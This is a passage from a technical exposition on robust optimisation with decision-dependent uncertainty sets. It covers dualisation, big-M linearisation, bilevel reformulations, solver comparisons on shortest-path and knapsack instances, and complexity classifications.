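The deviations are nonnegative and add up to at most 1, and ξ_CB is at most 0.2. The earlier scenario, with 0.8 on E-C and 0.2 on C-B, adds 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 32 = 12.8, so the worst case is at least that. To show that it is no more than 12.8, we need an argument that covers every scenario at once.

The constraints themselves supply it. Multiply the budget constraint by 8, multiply the limit on C-B by 24, and add the two:

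8ξ_AE + 8ξ_EC + 32ξ_CB ≤ 8 + 24 × 0.2 = 12.8

The left-hand side is at least the added length, because 8 is more than 7.65 and no deviation is negative. So no scenario adds more than 12.8, which confirms the worst-case length of 108.1.

The multipliers 8 and 24 are called dual variables. Other multipliers also give valid bounds, but weaker ones. Multiplying the budget constraint by 32 and ignoring the limit on C-B, for example, proves only that the added length is at most 32. Let p be the multiplier for the budget and q_e the multiplier for the limit on road e. Finding the best bound is then another linear programme, the dual of the first:

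min over p, q ≥ 0 of p + q_AE + q_EC + 0.2q_CB

subject to p + q_AE ≥ 7.65, p + q_EC ≥ 8, p + q_CB ≥ 32

The strong duality theorem guarantees that the best bound equals the true maximum if the uncertainty set isn't empty and the maximum is finite.

Dual variables also measure how much the worst-case value rises per unit increase in each limit. If the limit on C-B rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the worst case has 0.1 more of the budget on C-B and 0.1 less on E-C. This raises its value by 0.1 × (32 − 8) = 2.4, so the dual variable for that limit is 24.

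### Where the decision multiplies a dual variable

To show that a maximum is at most b, one has to check every scenario. To show that a minimum is at most b, one example is enough. After replacing the inner maximum by the dual minimum, the modeller can therefore drop the word "min" and let the solver look for suitable multipliers together with x and y. For the general set U(x) = { ξ : Dξ ≤ d + Δx }, the robust constraint becomes

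a·x + π·d + π·(Δx) ≤ b, with Dᵀπ = y and π ≥ 0

Here π is a list with one multiplier for each row of the set, and Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns swapped. The condition Dᵀπ = y requires the combined rows to reproduce the coefficients y. (In the road network they only have to be at least as large, because no deviation is negative.)

The term π·(Δx) multiplies dual variables by decisions. If the set is fixed, Δ is zero, the term vanishes and everything left is linear. This is why a linear problem with a fixed polyhedral uncertainty set is still a linear problem after a modeller makes it robust. In the road network the worst-case addition is

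pΓ + Σ q_e(1 − 0.8x_e)

and the awkward part is the product of q_e and x_e. If the decision changes the slope of a face instead of moving it, as in Zeng and Wang's more general sets, the product appears in the condition that replaces Dᵀπ = y.

The dual version doesn't solve the problem of empty sets. In the repair example with both reinforcement measures, the set required a bill of at least 100 and at most 90. The multipliers for the upper and lower limits must satisfy π₁ − π₂ = 1, and the bound they give is 90π₁ − 100π₂, which equals 90 − 10π₂. The solver can lower this bound without limit by raising π₂, so the computed bill can again be arbitrarily small.

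### Removing the product when the decision is yes or no

If x is 0 or 1, the product of q and x is either 0 or q itself. Linear inequalities can express this exactly. The modeller introduces a new variable w to stand for the product, chooses a number M that q will never need to exceed, and requires

0 ≤ w ≤ Mx and q − M(1 − x) ≤ w ≤ q

When x is 0, the first pair forces w to be 0. When x is 1, the second pair forces w to equal q. Modellers call this a big-M linearisation, and it is a special case of the McCormick envelope, a set of inequalities from 1976 that encloses the product of any two bounded quantities. The envelope is exact when one of the quantities is binary. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and standard commercial solvers accept it.

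If M is too small, the model overstates the worst case. With M = 20, the multiplier for C-B can't reach 24, so the solver has to raise p to 12, and the best bound on the added length is 12 + 0.2 × 20 = 16. The plan's worst case then appears to be 111.3 instead of the true 108.1, so the solver chooses the route A-E-F-G-H-B, at 109.15.

If M is too large, the answer is right but may take much longer to find. Solvers for integer problems usually work by branch and bound. They first let x take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easier problem, called a relaxation, whose optimal cost is a lower bound on the true one. Where the bound isn't good enough to settle the matter, they split the problem into a case with x = 0 and a case with x = 1, and repeat. A weak bound means more splitting. Suppose that strengthening C-B costs 4 and that the solver wants w to be 24, the full benefit:

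| M | Smallest x that allows w = 24 | Cost charged in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.096 |

With M = 1,000, strengthening the road costs almost nothing in the relaxation, so the relaxation's optimal cost is a poor guide to the cost of a real plan.

Nohadani and Sharma show how to find a safe value of M that isn't needlessly large. If the coefficients in y and D are all non-negative, the multiplier for an individual limit never has to exceed the coefficient of the quantity it limits, because raising one road's limit by a small amount can add at most that amount times the road's own coefficient. On the road network, this gives M = 32 for C-B and 8 for E-C.

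### Two smaller formulations

Nohadani and Sharma also propose two formulations that need fewer inequalities, for sets in which each yes-or-no decision lowers the limit on one uncertain quantity.

Their modified big-M formulation relies on the solver making q(1 − 0.8x) as small as possible. The product has a minus sign in this expression, so w needs upper limits to keep the solver from making it too large. The same expression can be written as 0.2q + 0.8q(1 − x), where the product has a plus sign. If r stands for the last term, the solver makes r as small as possible, so r needs only the lower limits r ≥ 0.8q − Mx and r ≥ 0.

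The other formulation splits each deviation into two parts. On C-B, a deviation of up to 0.2 is always possible, and a further 0.8 is possible only if the planner doesn't strengthen the road. The modeller always keeps both parts in the set, but subtracts a penalty from the effect of the second part when the planner strengthens the road. With a penalty of 32, the second part adds nothing to the length of C-B, and the worst case is still 12.8. Since the set no longer depends on x, the dual contains no product of x and a dual variable. The formulation resembles Zeng and Wang's "neutralization", except that it also handles partial protection.

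For a constraint with n uncertain quantities, the standard big-M version has 4n + 1 linear constraints and each alternative has 2n + 1, excluding non-negativity constraints. The alternatives' relaxations are no tighter, and if the constants match, all three versions give the same bound in the road network for any fractional x. Any speed advantage must therefore come from the smaller size or from better-chosen constants.

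Nohadani and Sharma timed the three versions on random road networks. They generated 100 networks of each size, from 50 to 300 nodes in steps of 25, with the nodes scattered over a square 100 units wide. They connected every pair of nodes, took the two furthest apart as the start and the destination, and deleted the longest 60 per cent of the roads so that no direct road was left between those two. The uncertainty budget was 2, and paying 1 lowered a road's largest deviation by 20 per cent. All three versions found the same solutions. The median solution time rose with network size for all of them, and the gap between the slower standard version and the other two widened. The modified big-M version had the lowest median.

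In the penalty version, the worst-case route length is also convex in x and y, because it is the maximum of linear functions, one for each scenario in a fixed set. A solver can therefore start with a few scenarios and add another scenario's constraint only when the current plan violates it. Nohadani and Sharma tried this on the shortest-path problem, but it converged slowly and needed many added constraints.

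### Robust and stochastic plans compared

In the same study, Nohadani and Sharma compared robust and stochastic plans, with and without the option of paying to strengthen roads and so reduce the uncertainty, by testing them on randomly generated road lengths. In the stochastic version, each road's deviation is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and its limit, and strengthening the road lowers the limit.

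Stochastic plans had a lower average cost and robust plans had a much lower worst-case cost, whether or not strengthening was allowed. This is unsurprising, because each method optimises the criterion on which it did better.

The two kinds of planner also value strengthening differently. With a reduction of 20 per cent, strengthening a road of length d saves 0.05d on average. In the worst case it saves 0.1d, if the budget is large enough for every road on the route to deviate fully. If strengthening a road costs 1, the stochastic planner strengthens roads on the route that are longer than 20, and the robust planner strengthens those longer than 10.

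### When the planner can choose how much

The linearisation is exact because x is either 0 or 1. If the planner can also strengthen a road halfway, the inequalities only bound the product. With M = 32, q = 16 and x = 0.5, the product is 8, but w can be anything from 0 to 16.

The difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in its dual. Suppose a route has two roads, a full deviation adds 10 to either, and the uncertainty budget is 1. Fully strengthening a road costs 1 and lowers its limit from 1 to 0.2.

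| Strengthening | Added length in the worst case | Cost of strengthening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One road fully | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Both roads by half | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Both roads fully | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Strengthening one road moves the whole deviation to the other. Strengthening both by half leaves each with a limit of 0.6, which is still enough for the two deviations to use up the budget. The worst case improves only when the two limits add up to less than 1. A method that starts with no strengthening and moves in small steps would stop immediately, because every small step from there raises the cost, although the best plan costs 4 less.

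When the decision moves the faces of the set, the worst case is a concave function of x for any fixed y. A concave function is shaped like an upside-down bowl, so when minimising it there can be several points that no small step improves. Nohadani and Sharma give no reformulation for continuous x and refer readers to global optimisation methods. These typically divide the range of x into short intervals, on which the McCormick inequalities fit the product more closely, and discard intervals that can't contain the best solution. If x can take only a few values, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, extra binary variables make an exact reformulation possible, but the number of constraints grows roughly in proportion to the number of values.

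### The worst case as an opponent's reply

The inner maximum can also be read as the reply of an imaginary opponent who sees the plan and then chooses the most damaging ξ in U(x). This reading describes the order of the two optimisations and connects the subject to an older body of theory and a different set of solvers.

A semi-infinite problem has finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints, one for each element of an index set. Robust optimisation with a fixed uncertainty set has this form, with ξ as the index. In a generalised semi-infinite problem, the index set depends on the decision variables (Guerra Vázquez, Rückmann and colleagues, *Generalized semi-infinite programming*). A robust problem with a decision-dependent uncertainty set is therefore a generalised semi-infinite problem.

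The NEOS Guide's *Basic Concepts* warns that the acceptable decisions in such problems, even linear ones, may form a set that is neither convex nor closed, so it can lack part of its boundary. This can happen when the uncertainty set is empty. Suppose the owner in the repair example can buy any amount z of reinforcement between 0 and 2, at 10 per unit, and the model puts the bill between 100 and 140 − 25z. At z = 1.6 the only possible bill is 100, and the total cost is 116. For any z above 1.6 the set is empty, so the model counts only the cost of reinforcement, 10z. The total can then come as close to 16 as the owner likes but never reach it, so the model has no best solution.

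*A lifting method for generalized semi-infinite programs* points out that even checking whether a given x is acceptable requires solving a maximisation problem. Generalised semi-infinite problems can therefore be treated as bilevel problems, in which a leader decides first and a follower then optimises in response. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the idea in the 1930s to describe a firm that commits to its output before a competitor does. Stein's *Bi-level strategies in semi-infinite programming* (2003) was the first book to use this bilevel structure systematically. Lefebvre and colleagues credit Stein with first noticing the similarity between bilevel and robust optimisation, though the two fields continued to develop largely separately.

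A bilevel problem is generally incomplete until we specify how the follower breaks ties. Suppose a council sets road tolls and a haulier takes the cheapest route. If two routes cost the haulier the same and one of them passes a school, the council can't evaluate its tolls without knowing which route the haulier will take. Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025) describe the two standard answers. The optimistic version assumes that the follower chooses whichever of its best replies is best for the leader, and the pessimistic version assumes that it chooses the one that is worst for the leader. Researchers have worked more on the optimistic version, which is easier to handle.

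Ties between the follower's best responses don't matter when the follower represents the worst case. If delaying either of two roads adds the same length to the route, the opponent is indifferent between them, and so is the planner. *Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Linear Decision-Dependent Robust Optimization* (Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason, which is that the leader's problem depends only on the value the follower achieves, not on which response achieves it. The optimistic and pessimistic versions are therefore equivalent, so a planner can use software written for the optimistic one.

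The translation also works in the other direction. Goerigk, Kurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Connections between Robust and Bilevel Optimization*, made the first systematic comparison of the two fields and showed that optimistic bilevel problems and decision-dependent robust problems are equivalent. To turn a bilevel problem into a robust one, the leader writes down the follower's reply y as part of the plan, on two conditions. The reply must be open to the follower after the decision x, and it must cost the follower no more than any alternative:

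(follower's cost of y) ≤ (follower's cost of u) for every u in U(x)

Here U(x) contains everything the follower could do after the leader chooses x. It must depend on x because the leader's decision can open or close some of the follower's options. For other kinds of robust problem, Goerigk and colleagues found that a bilevel version usually exists, but that bilevel problems do not always have a robust version.

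Pessimistic bilevel problems contain a decision-dependent uncertainty set more directly. The leader has to guard against every best reply, and the set of best replies changes with x. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) describes this problem's equivalence to a generalised semi-infinite one as well known. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, extend the set to include near-optimal replies. In their example, the leader wants the smallest x ≥ 0 for which the follower's reply is at least 1 − x/10, and the follower chooses the largest number up to 1 + x/10. If the follower optimises exactly, x = 0 is enough. But if the reply can fall short of the best by 0.1, it could be 0.9 at x = 0, which is too low, so the leader needs x = 0.5.

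### Dualising or solving the bilevel problem

For continuous uncertainty sets, the equivalence gives a planner two routes to a problem without an inner maximum. One is to replace the maximum by its dual, as above. The other is to write down the bilevel problem and then state, as constraints, that the follower's choice is optimal. This version contains the dual variables too, but it keeps ξ as a variable, requires it to lie in U(x), and adds

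ξ·y ≥ π·(d + Δx)

No scenario can give a value above the dual bound, so this inequality makes the value at ξ equal to the bound, and ξ is therefore a worst case. If a planner needs only the worst-case value, the additional constraints are useful only for excluding any x for which U(x) is empty.

In the latest version of their computational study, dated 24 November 2026, Lefebvre and colleagues compare the two routes on three problems: the shortest-path problem, the knapsack problem with uncertain weights, and a portfolio problem. In the portfolio problem, an investor divides money among at most 50 assets with uncertain expected returns, and the portfolio's variance is capped. They test each problem with two kinds of uncertainty set. In a budgeted set, the planner pays to lower individual limits. In a knapsack set, the limit on a weighted sum of the deviations grows with the number of items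 chosen, as in Poss's models. For each combination of problem and set, they generate 100 instances and give each method two hours per instance.

| Problem | Budgeted set | Knapsack set |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | Dualisation solved 17 more | Both solved all 100, dualisation faster |
| Knapsack | Dualisation solved 5 more | Bilevel version solved 10 more |
| Portfolio | Dualisation solved 24 more | Dualisation solved 10 more |

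Lefebvre and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of constraints each set adds to the bilevel version. A knapsack set adds one, while a budgeted set adds one for the budget and one for each uncertain quantity. Dualisation is therefore the sensible default for continuous sets, but the bilevel version is competitive when few constraints describe the set.

Some of these instances are easier than their solution times suggest. In the shortest-path tests with budgeted sets, Γ was 1 per cent of the number of roads, or at least 22. A sensible route uses far fewer roads than Γ, so every road on it can deviate fully and the budget has no effect. A planner could then give each road of length d the smaller of two costs, 1.5d without strengthening or 1.4d plus the cost of strengthening, and run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm. Dualisation nevertheless solved only one instance with 275 nodes,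 and the bilevel version solved none with more than 200. The test therefore shows much more about how solvers handle the two formulations than about how hard the underlying problem is.

The same reasoning explains another of their results. The best plans strengthened almost every road on the route when strengthening a road cost 1, and none when it cost 5. Strengthening a road of length d saves 0.1d in the worst case, so at a cost of 5 it is worthwhile only for roads longer than 50. Once the longest 60 per cent of roads are deleted from such a network, the rest are rarely longer than about 45.

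### Uncertainty in whole units

Duality fails when the uncertain quantities must be whole numbers, as when a bridge either collapses or doesn't. Suppose an attacker has 5 units of effort and needs 3 to block either of two roads. Blocking the first adds 10 to a journey and blocking the second adds 9. The attacker can block only one, so the worst case is 10. The dual ignores the whole-number requirement, so its best bound is 16, which is what blocking the first road and two-thirds of the second would add. A planner who used this bound would be safe but would spend money on protection against an attack that can't happen.

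The bilevel reading does not have this difficulty, because the follower's problem can be integer or continuous. Lefebvre and colleagues tested this by comparing MibS, an open-source solver for integer bilevel problems, with Yasol, the only well-maintained public solver they knew of that could already handle decision-dependent robust problems with integer uncertainty. Yasol solves quantified integer programmes, which have the form "there is an x such that for every ξ the constraints hold". They gave Yasol two versions of each problem, which differ in how they represent the products of the planner's and opponent's variables.

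On shortest-path problems with integer budgeted sets, MibS solved 95 of 100 instances, while the two versions of Yasol solved 29 and 32. On knapsack problems with the same type of set, MibS solved 36 and the Yasol versions solved 25 and 17. With integer knapsack sets, MibS solved nearly all the shortest-path instances, while one Yasol version solved 82 and the other 27. On knapsack problems with these sets, MibS solved 30 more than the better Yasol version. Lefebvre and colleagues expected MibS to do better because Yasol is built for a wider class of problems.

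The instances were small, with at most 20 nodes in the shortest-path networks, compared with up to 300 for continuous sets. Even a 20-node network becomes large for a solver once the products are linearised, because the follower's problem in the bilevel version then has more than 1,200 constraints.

For the budgeted sets, however, a planner needs neither solver. If each quantity deviates fully or not at all, and the only other limit is on how many can deviate, the opponent picks the unprotected quantities that do the most damage. Once Γ is rounded down to a whole number, allowing partial deviations would not increase the damage, so the continuous maximum equals the integer one and the planner can dualise as before. The knapsack sets test the bilevel approach better, because their dual bound can exceed the true worst case, as it did for the attacker with 5 units of effort.

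### Methods built for integer worst cases

General bilevel solvers do not use the facts that ties are harmless and that only the worst-case value matters. The branch-and-cut method of Lefebvre and colleagues uses both. It starts without the robust constraint and searches over x and a single number η, which stands for the worst-case value. Whenever the search finds a plan with whole-number decisions, the method solves the opponent's problem for that plan. If the plan violates the robust constraint, the method either adds an inequality, called a cut, that excludes the plan or continues to split the problem.

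The most effective cuts apply when protecting an item makes it immune and any part of a possible attack is also a possible attack. Suppose the opponent's best reply to one plan is to destroy bridges 1 and 4. If a later plan protects bridge 1, the opponent can still destroy bridge 4. So for every plan, the worst-case damage is at least the damage from destroying whichever of these two bridges the plan leaves unprotected. This bound is an interdiction cut, and each attack the search finds gives one that holds for every plan. Zeng and Wang's neutralisation relied on the same condition.

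For other sets, the method can use intersection cuts, which come from bilevel optimisation. It constructs a region whose interior contains a rejected plan but no acceptable plan, and removes part of that region from the search.

Lefebvre and colleagues tested the method on two groups of 100 knapsack problems with 20 to 100 items. In one group, the planner could pay to protect individual items. In the other, the opponent's budget depended on which items the planner packed. The table gives the number solved within two hours. The "bilevel" rows give results for the same kind of search with the opponent's variables kept in it.

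| Method | Protecting items | Budget depends on items packed |
|---|---|---|
| Interdiction cuts | 97 | does not apply |
| Robust search, intersection cuts | 52 | 58 |
| Robust search, no special cuts | 42 | 62 |
| Bilevel search, intersection cuts | 45 | 26 |
| Bilevel search, no special cuts | 39 | 0 |
| MibS | 43 | 45 |
| Yasol | 41 | 41 |

Interdiction cuts make more difference than anything else in the table when they apply. MibS has its own techniques for such problems but didn't detect the structure in these instances, so it could probably do better than 43. Intersection cuts are less effective, and in the second group the robust search did slightly better without them.

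Problems with more constraints on the opponent also tended to be easier. In the second group, the robust search without special cuts solved 8 of 25 instances when the uncertainty set had one constraint and 20 of 25 when it had 100. Extra constraints make the model larger, but they leave the opponent fewer options.

The researchers also took 223 integer bilevel problems from a public library and rewrote them as robust problems. With intersection cuts, the robust search solved 129 and the bilevel search solved 119. Both searches ran on the rewritten problems, which are larger than the originals, so the result doesn't show that converting a bilevel problem is better than solving it directly.

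*On solving integer robust optimization problems with integer decision-dependent uncertainty sets* (Lozano and Borrero, 2025) takes a different approach to the same class of problems. In one of its bilevel versions, each robust constraint has its own follower. This matters when the same uncertain quantities appear in several constraints, because the worst scenario for one constraint may be harmless for another, and a single follower couldn't choose both.

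One of their methods is column-and-constraint generation, which starts with a few scenarios and adds variables and constraints whenever it finds a more damaging scenario. It uses binary variables to record how each scenario depends on the planner's decisions. It solved small and medium-sized instances within a few minutes. Another method uses decision diagrams, networks in which each path represents one combination of values for the uncertain quantities. The worst combination is then the longest path, and duality applies to the problem of finding it even though the quantities are whole numbers. This method was faster on problems with a single robust constraint.

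Lozano and Borrero also used column-and-constraint generation to plan maintenance on a network whose links may fail, where the route has to satisfy additional constraints. The method solved instances with hundreds of nodes and about a thousand links in a few minutes. Lefebvre and colleagues tested MibS on networks of only 20 nodes, but they were solving a different problem, so the methods can't be compared directly by network size.

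## How much harder the problem becomes

Dualisation turns a robust linear problem into an ordinary linear programme if the uncertainty set is fixed, but a decision-dependent set introduces products of decision and dual variables, which require integer variables or global optimisation to handle. Complexity theory helps show whether another reformulation could avoid this extra work.

The theory classifies yes-or-no questions. For a robust problem, the question is whether any plan has a worst-case cost of at most v. An instance is one such question with all its numbers filled in, and its size is the number of digits it takes to write them down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Five classes matter here:

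- P contains the questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. If the question is whether there is a route of at most 100 km, the route itself is a certificate.
- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains questions of the form "is there an x such that every ξ meets a given condition?", where x and ξ have short descriptions and the condition is quick to check.
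- The existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ, contains questions that a computer can translate in polynomial time into "do real numbers exist that satisfy this system of polynomial equations and inequalities?"

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class has a polynomial-time translation into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers expect P and NP to differ, but nobody has proved it. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) explain in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* that ∃ℝ contains all of NP and that most researchers think the two are unlikely to be equal. How ∃ℝ relates to Σ₂ᵖ is unknown.

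### A logic puzzle inside an uncertainty set

Nohadani and Sharma show that robust linear problems with decision-dependent uncertainty sets are NP-hard by using them to express 3-satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-satisfiability is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", each with three terms. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

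Take that one clause. The planner chooses x₁, x₂ and x₃ anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. There is one uncertain quantity, and each term of the clause gives it a lower limit:

U(x) = { ξ : ξ ≥ x₁, ξ ≥ x₂, ξ ≥ 1 − x₃, ξ ≤ 1 }

The planner wants the largest z that satisfies z ≤ ξ for every ξ in U(x). The worst case is the smallest possible ξ, which equals the highest of the three lower limits.

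| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Lower limits on ξ | Largest z | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | true |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | true |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 | neither |

So z reaches its target of 1 only if at least one term is exactly 1, which makes the clause true.

Each of the m clauses has one uncertain quantity ξᵢ, and the planner maximises the worst case of their sum. No ξᵢ can exceed 1, so the sum reaches m in the worst case only if every clause has a term equal to 1. The planner can then round any fractional variable either way, because the terms that equal 1 don't involve it. Conversely, any true-or-false choice that satisfies all the clauses gives a worst case of m. An algorithm that always found the best robust plan would therefore also solve 3-satisfiability.

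One clause is easy to satisfy, but satisfying them all is hard because variables appear in many clauses, and making x₃ false may satisfy one clause and leave another unsatisfied. Nohadani and Sharma write every clause with two plain variables and one negated one. A formula with only such clauses is easy, because making every variable true satisfies it. But the construction works for any pattern of negations, with a lower limit of x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one.

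None of the planner's variables has to be a whole number, but the uncertainty set has the same effect as an integer requirement because it makes extreme choices better for the planner than intermediate ones. In the example with two roads, strengthening both by half achieved nothing for a similar reason.

### Whether a short certificate exists

Nohadani and Sharma call the problem "NP-complete". They prove that it is NP-hard but give no argument that it belongs to NP, which would require a short certificate for every instance whose answer is "yes". The natural candidate is the plan together with its dual variables π. The conditions on them are linear except for the product π·(Δx), so each uncertain constraint contributes one quadratic inequality.

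*Mixed-integer Quadratic Programming is in NP* (Del Pia, Dey and Molinaro, 2014) proves that if a system of linear inequalities and exactly one quadratic inequality has a solution, it has one that is short to write down, even if some variables must be whole numbers. *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (Poss, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to show that the robust problem is in NP if it has one uncertain constraint and the decision affects only the right-hand side of the set. An uncertain cost counts as an uncertain constraint. The problem in Nohadani and Sharma's proof has this form, so their label is correct for it.

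Their general model allows any number of uncertain constraints, and two are enough to cause trouble. Suppose x lies between 0 and 3 and must satisfy

ξx ≤ 2 for every ξ between 0 and x

ξx ≥ 2 for every ξ between x and 3

The worst case in both constraints is ξ = x, so together they require x² = 2. The only acceptable plan is √2, which is irrational. With either constraint alone, the planner could choose a rational number such as 1 or 1.5.

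√2 still has a short description, as the positive solution of x² = 2, but solutions to larger systems can take much longer to write down. Del Pia and colleagues give the example of a list of whole numbers in which the first is at least 2 and each later one is at least the square of the one before. The 31st number then has more than 300 million digits. Keeping the variables small doesn't help, because writing out a tiny fraction can take just as many digits. *Complexity, Exactness, and Rationality in Polynomial Optimization* (Bienstock, Del Pia and Hildebrand, 2020) constructs quadratic systems that always have fractional solutions and in which no variable exceeds 4 in size. For some of these systems, the length of the shortest fractional solution grows exponentially with the size of the system.

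The device that produced √2 can express any quadratic inequality. If x is non-negative and Q is a table of known numbers, then "ξ·x ≤ b for every ξ ≤ Qx" means the same as x·(Qx) ≤ b, because the worst ξ is Qx. A robust problem with many uncertain constraints can therefore express any system of quadratic inequalities in non-negative variables. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is ∃ℝ-complete, so Nohadani and Sharma's general model is in NP only if NP and ∃ℝ are equal.

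If the decision changes the coefficients on the left-hand side of the set, as in Zeng and Wang's model, one uncertain constraint is enough. The products then appear in the conditions that link the dual variables to the coefficients y, and there is one such condition for each uncertain quantity. Poss and colleagues use some of these conditions to force the dual variables to equal the decisions, which turns the others into quadratic inequalities in x. For continuous decisions, the position is therefore:

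| What the decision changes in the set | One uncertain constraint | Any number of uncertain constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand side only | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Coefficients | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

The 2018 and 2026 results agree that all of these problems are at least NP-hard and differ only on which ones belong to NP.

### Linear bilevel problems are in NP

The case with one uncertain constraint also settles whether bilevel problems are in NP when the leader's and follower's problems are both linear. Researchers had long known that these problems are NP-hard, and had often rewritten them as mixed-integer linear programmes, which suggests that they are in NP. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (Buchheim, 2023) reports that nobody had published a rigorous proof of membership.

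Buchheim's certificate is a basis of the follower's problem, a list of the variables that may be non-zero in a particular kind of best reply. The leader's decision changes only the right-hand side of the follower's constraints, so it doesn't affect whether the basis passes the cost test for optimality. Once the basis is known, the remaining conditions on both parties' decisions are all linear, and a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution.

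Poss and colleagues give a different proof, which uses the translation of bilevel problems into robust ones that Goerigk and colleagues studied. The translated problem has one uncertain constraint, and x affects only the right-hand side of the constraints that define U(x), so the problem is in NP. U(x) can't be empty, because it always contains the follower's reply included in the leader's plan.

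Buchheim's argument also bears on the choice of M in big-M reformulations of bilevel problems. Earlier researchers had shown that checking whether a given M is large enough is coNP-complete, and concluded that there was no hope of an efficient general method for computing a valid one. Buchheim shows that this doesn't follow, because a planner can compute an M that is certainly large enough without being able to check smaller values. But such an M may be too large to be practical. For 20 equations with whole-number data no larger than 10, one of the bounds in the proof is about 2 × 10³⁸.

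### Fixed and decision-dependent sets compared

Poss and colleagues classify robust linear problems by whether the decisions, the uncertain quantities and any recourse decisions are continuous or integer. The table gives their results for continuous uncertain quantities in polyhedral sets, where the decision may change the coefficients. In the two-stage rows, the planner also makes a continuous recourse decision after learning ξ.

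| Problem | Decisions taken before ξ is known | Fixed set | Decision-dependent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | continuous | P | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Single-stage | bounded integers | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Single-stage | unbounded integers | NP-complete | undecidable |
| Two-stage | continuous | coNP-complete | hard for ∃ℝ and Σ₂ᵖ, exact class unknown |
| Two-stage | bounded integers | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
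| Two-stage | unbounded integers | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | undecidable |

Allowing fractional decisions makes a single-stage problem easier when the uncertainty set is fixed, but harder when the set depends on the decision, unless NP and ∃ℝ are equal. If x consists of bounded whole numbers, it has a short description. Once x is known, U(x) is an ordinary polyhedron and the conditions on the dual variables are linear, so x and the dual variables together form a short certificate. A fractional x may have no short description, as the squaring examples show.

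For the same reason, decision dependence leaves the class unchanged for two-stage problems with bounded integers. For a given x, the rest of the problem is the same as with a fixed set. With continuous first-stage decisions and a fixed set, a "no" has a short certificate, consisting of at most n + 1 scenarios that no first-stage plan can cope with together, where n is the number of first-stage variables. This argument fails when the scenarios change with the plan. To prove that the problem is then hard for Σ₂ᵖ, Poss and colleagues design a recourse decision that compensates the planner heavily whenever the imaginary opponent chooses a fractional value. The opponent therefore keeps to 0 and 1, so the problem can express a puzzle about whole numbers even though all its variables are continuous.

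If the uncertain quantities must be whole numbers, a single-stage problem with bounded integer decisions is Σ₂ᵖ-complete whether the uncertainty set is fixed or decision-dependent. With bounded continuous decisions, the problem is coNP-complete for a fixed set and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for a decision-dependent one.

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly in finite time. If every decision has an upper limit, a computer can in principle try all the whole-number plans. Without limits, it needs a point at which to stop searching. Linear constraints provide one, because if a whole-number solution exists, there is also one of modest size. This isn't always true of quadratic constraints. For example, the smallest positive whole numbers that satisfy p² − 61q² = 1 are p = 1,766,319,049 and q = 226,153,980. Del Pia and colleagues note that no algorithm can determine whether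 an arbitrary system with 58 integer variables, 1,711 continuous ones and about 3,400 quadratic inequalities has a solution. A decision-dependent set can express such systems. Planners rarely face this problem, since budgets and physical space limit what they can build or buy.

### What this means for ordinary instances

If P and NP differ, no algorithm correctly solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, but an algorithm may still be fast on the instances a planner meets. In Nohadani and Sharma's proof, the uncertainty sets encode a logic puzzle, and one decision can change the limits on many quantities. In their road networks, each decision affects only one road, and they solved instances with 300 nodes.

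Similar instances can also be easier as a group than the general problem's complexity class suggests. Lefebvre and colleagues' shortest-path tests with continuous budgeted sets amounted to ordinary shortest-path problems, which are in P. Their problems with integer budgeted sets were in NP because dualisation still worked, although robust problems with integer uncertainty are in general Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Poss and colleagues say their results theoretically justify the difficulty researchers have observed in practice. That is reasonable for the field as a whole, but it doesn't explain the long running times in Lefebvre and colleagues' tests.

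Two problems in the same complexity class can take different amounts of effort to solve. With yes-or-no decisions, fixed and decision-dependent uncertainty sets both give NP-complete problems, but the decision-dependent version has extra variables and often a weak relaxation.

The complexity class is a better guide to which methods can work. A mixed-integer linear programme of polynomial size can only express questions in NP. If NP and Σ₂ᵖ differ, as most researchers believe, Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems have no compact reformulation of this kind. They need other methods, such as adding scenarios or cuts during the search.

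For problems that are complete for ∃ℝ, a planner might avoid the difficulty by choosing only multiples of 0.01. If the decisions are bounded, this brings the single-stage problem back into NP. But it can also exclude every acceptable plan, as it would in the example where x has to be √2. Numerical solvers usually allow small violations of the constraints instead, so they would accept a value very close to √2. Bienstock and colleagues show that this can be risky, because a point that violates the constraints very slightly may have a far better objective value than any point that satisfies them. Deciding whether a given near-solution is misleading in this way is NP-hard.

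## Problems where part of the decision waits until the uncertainty is resolved

Single-stage models don't suit plans that leave something open. A firm has to build its depots in advance, but it can decide each morning which depot serves which customer. Zeng and Wang's two-stage model separates the two kinds of decision:

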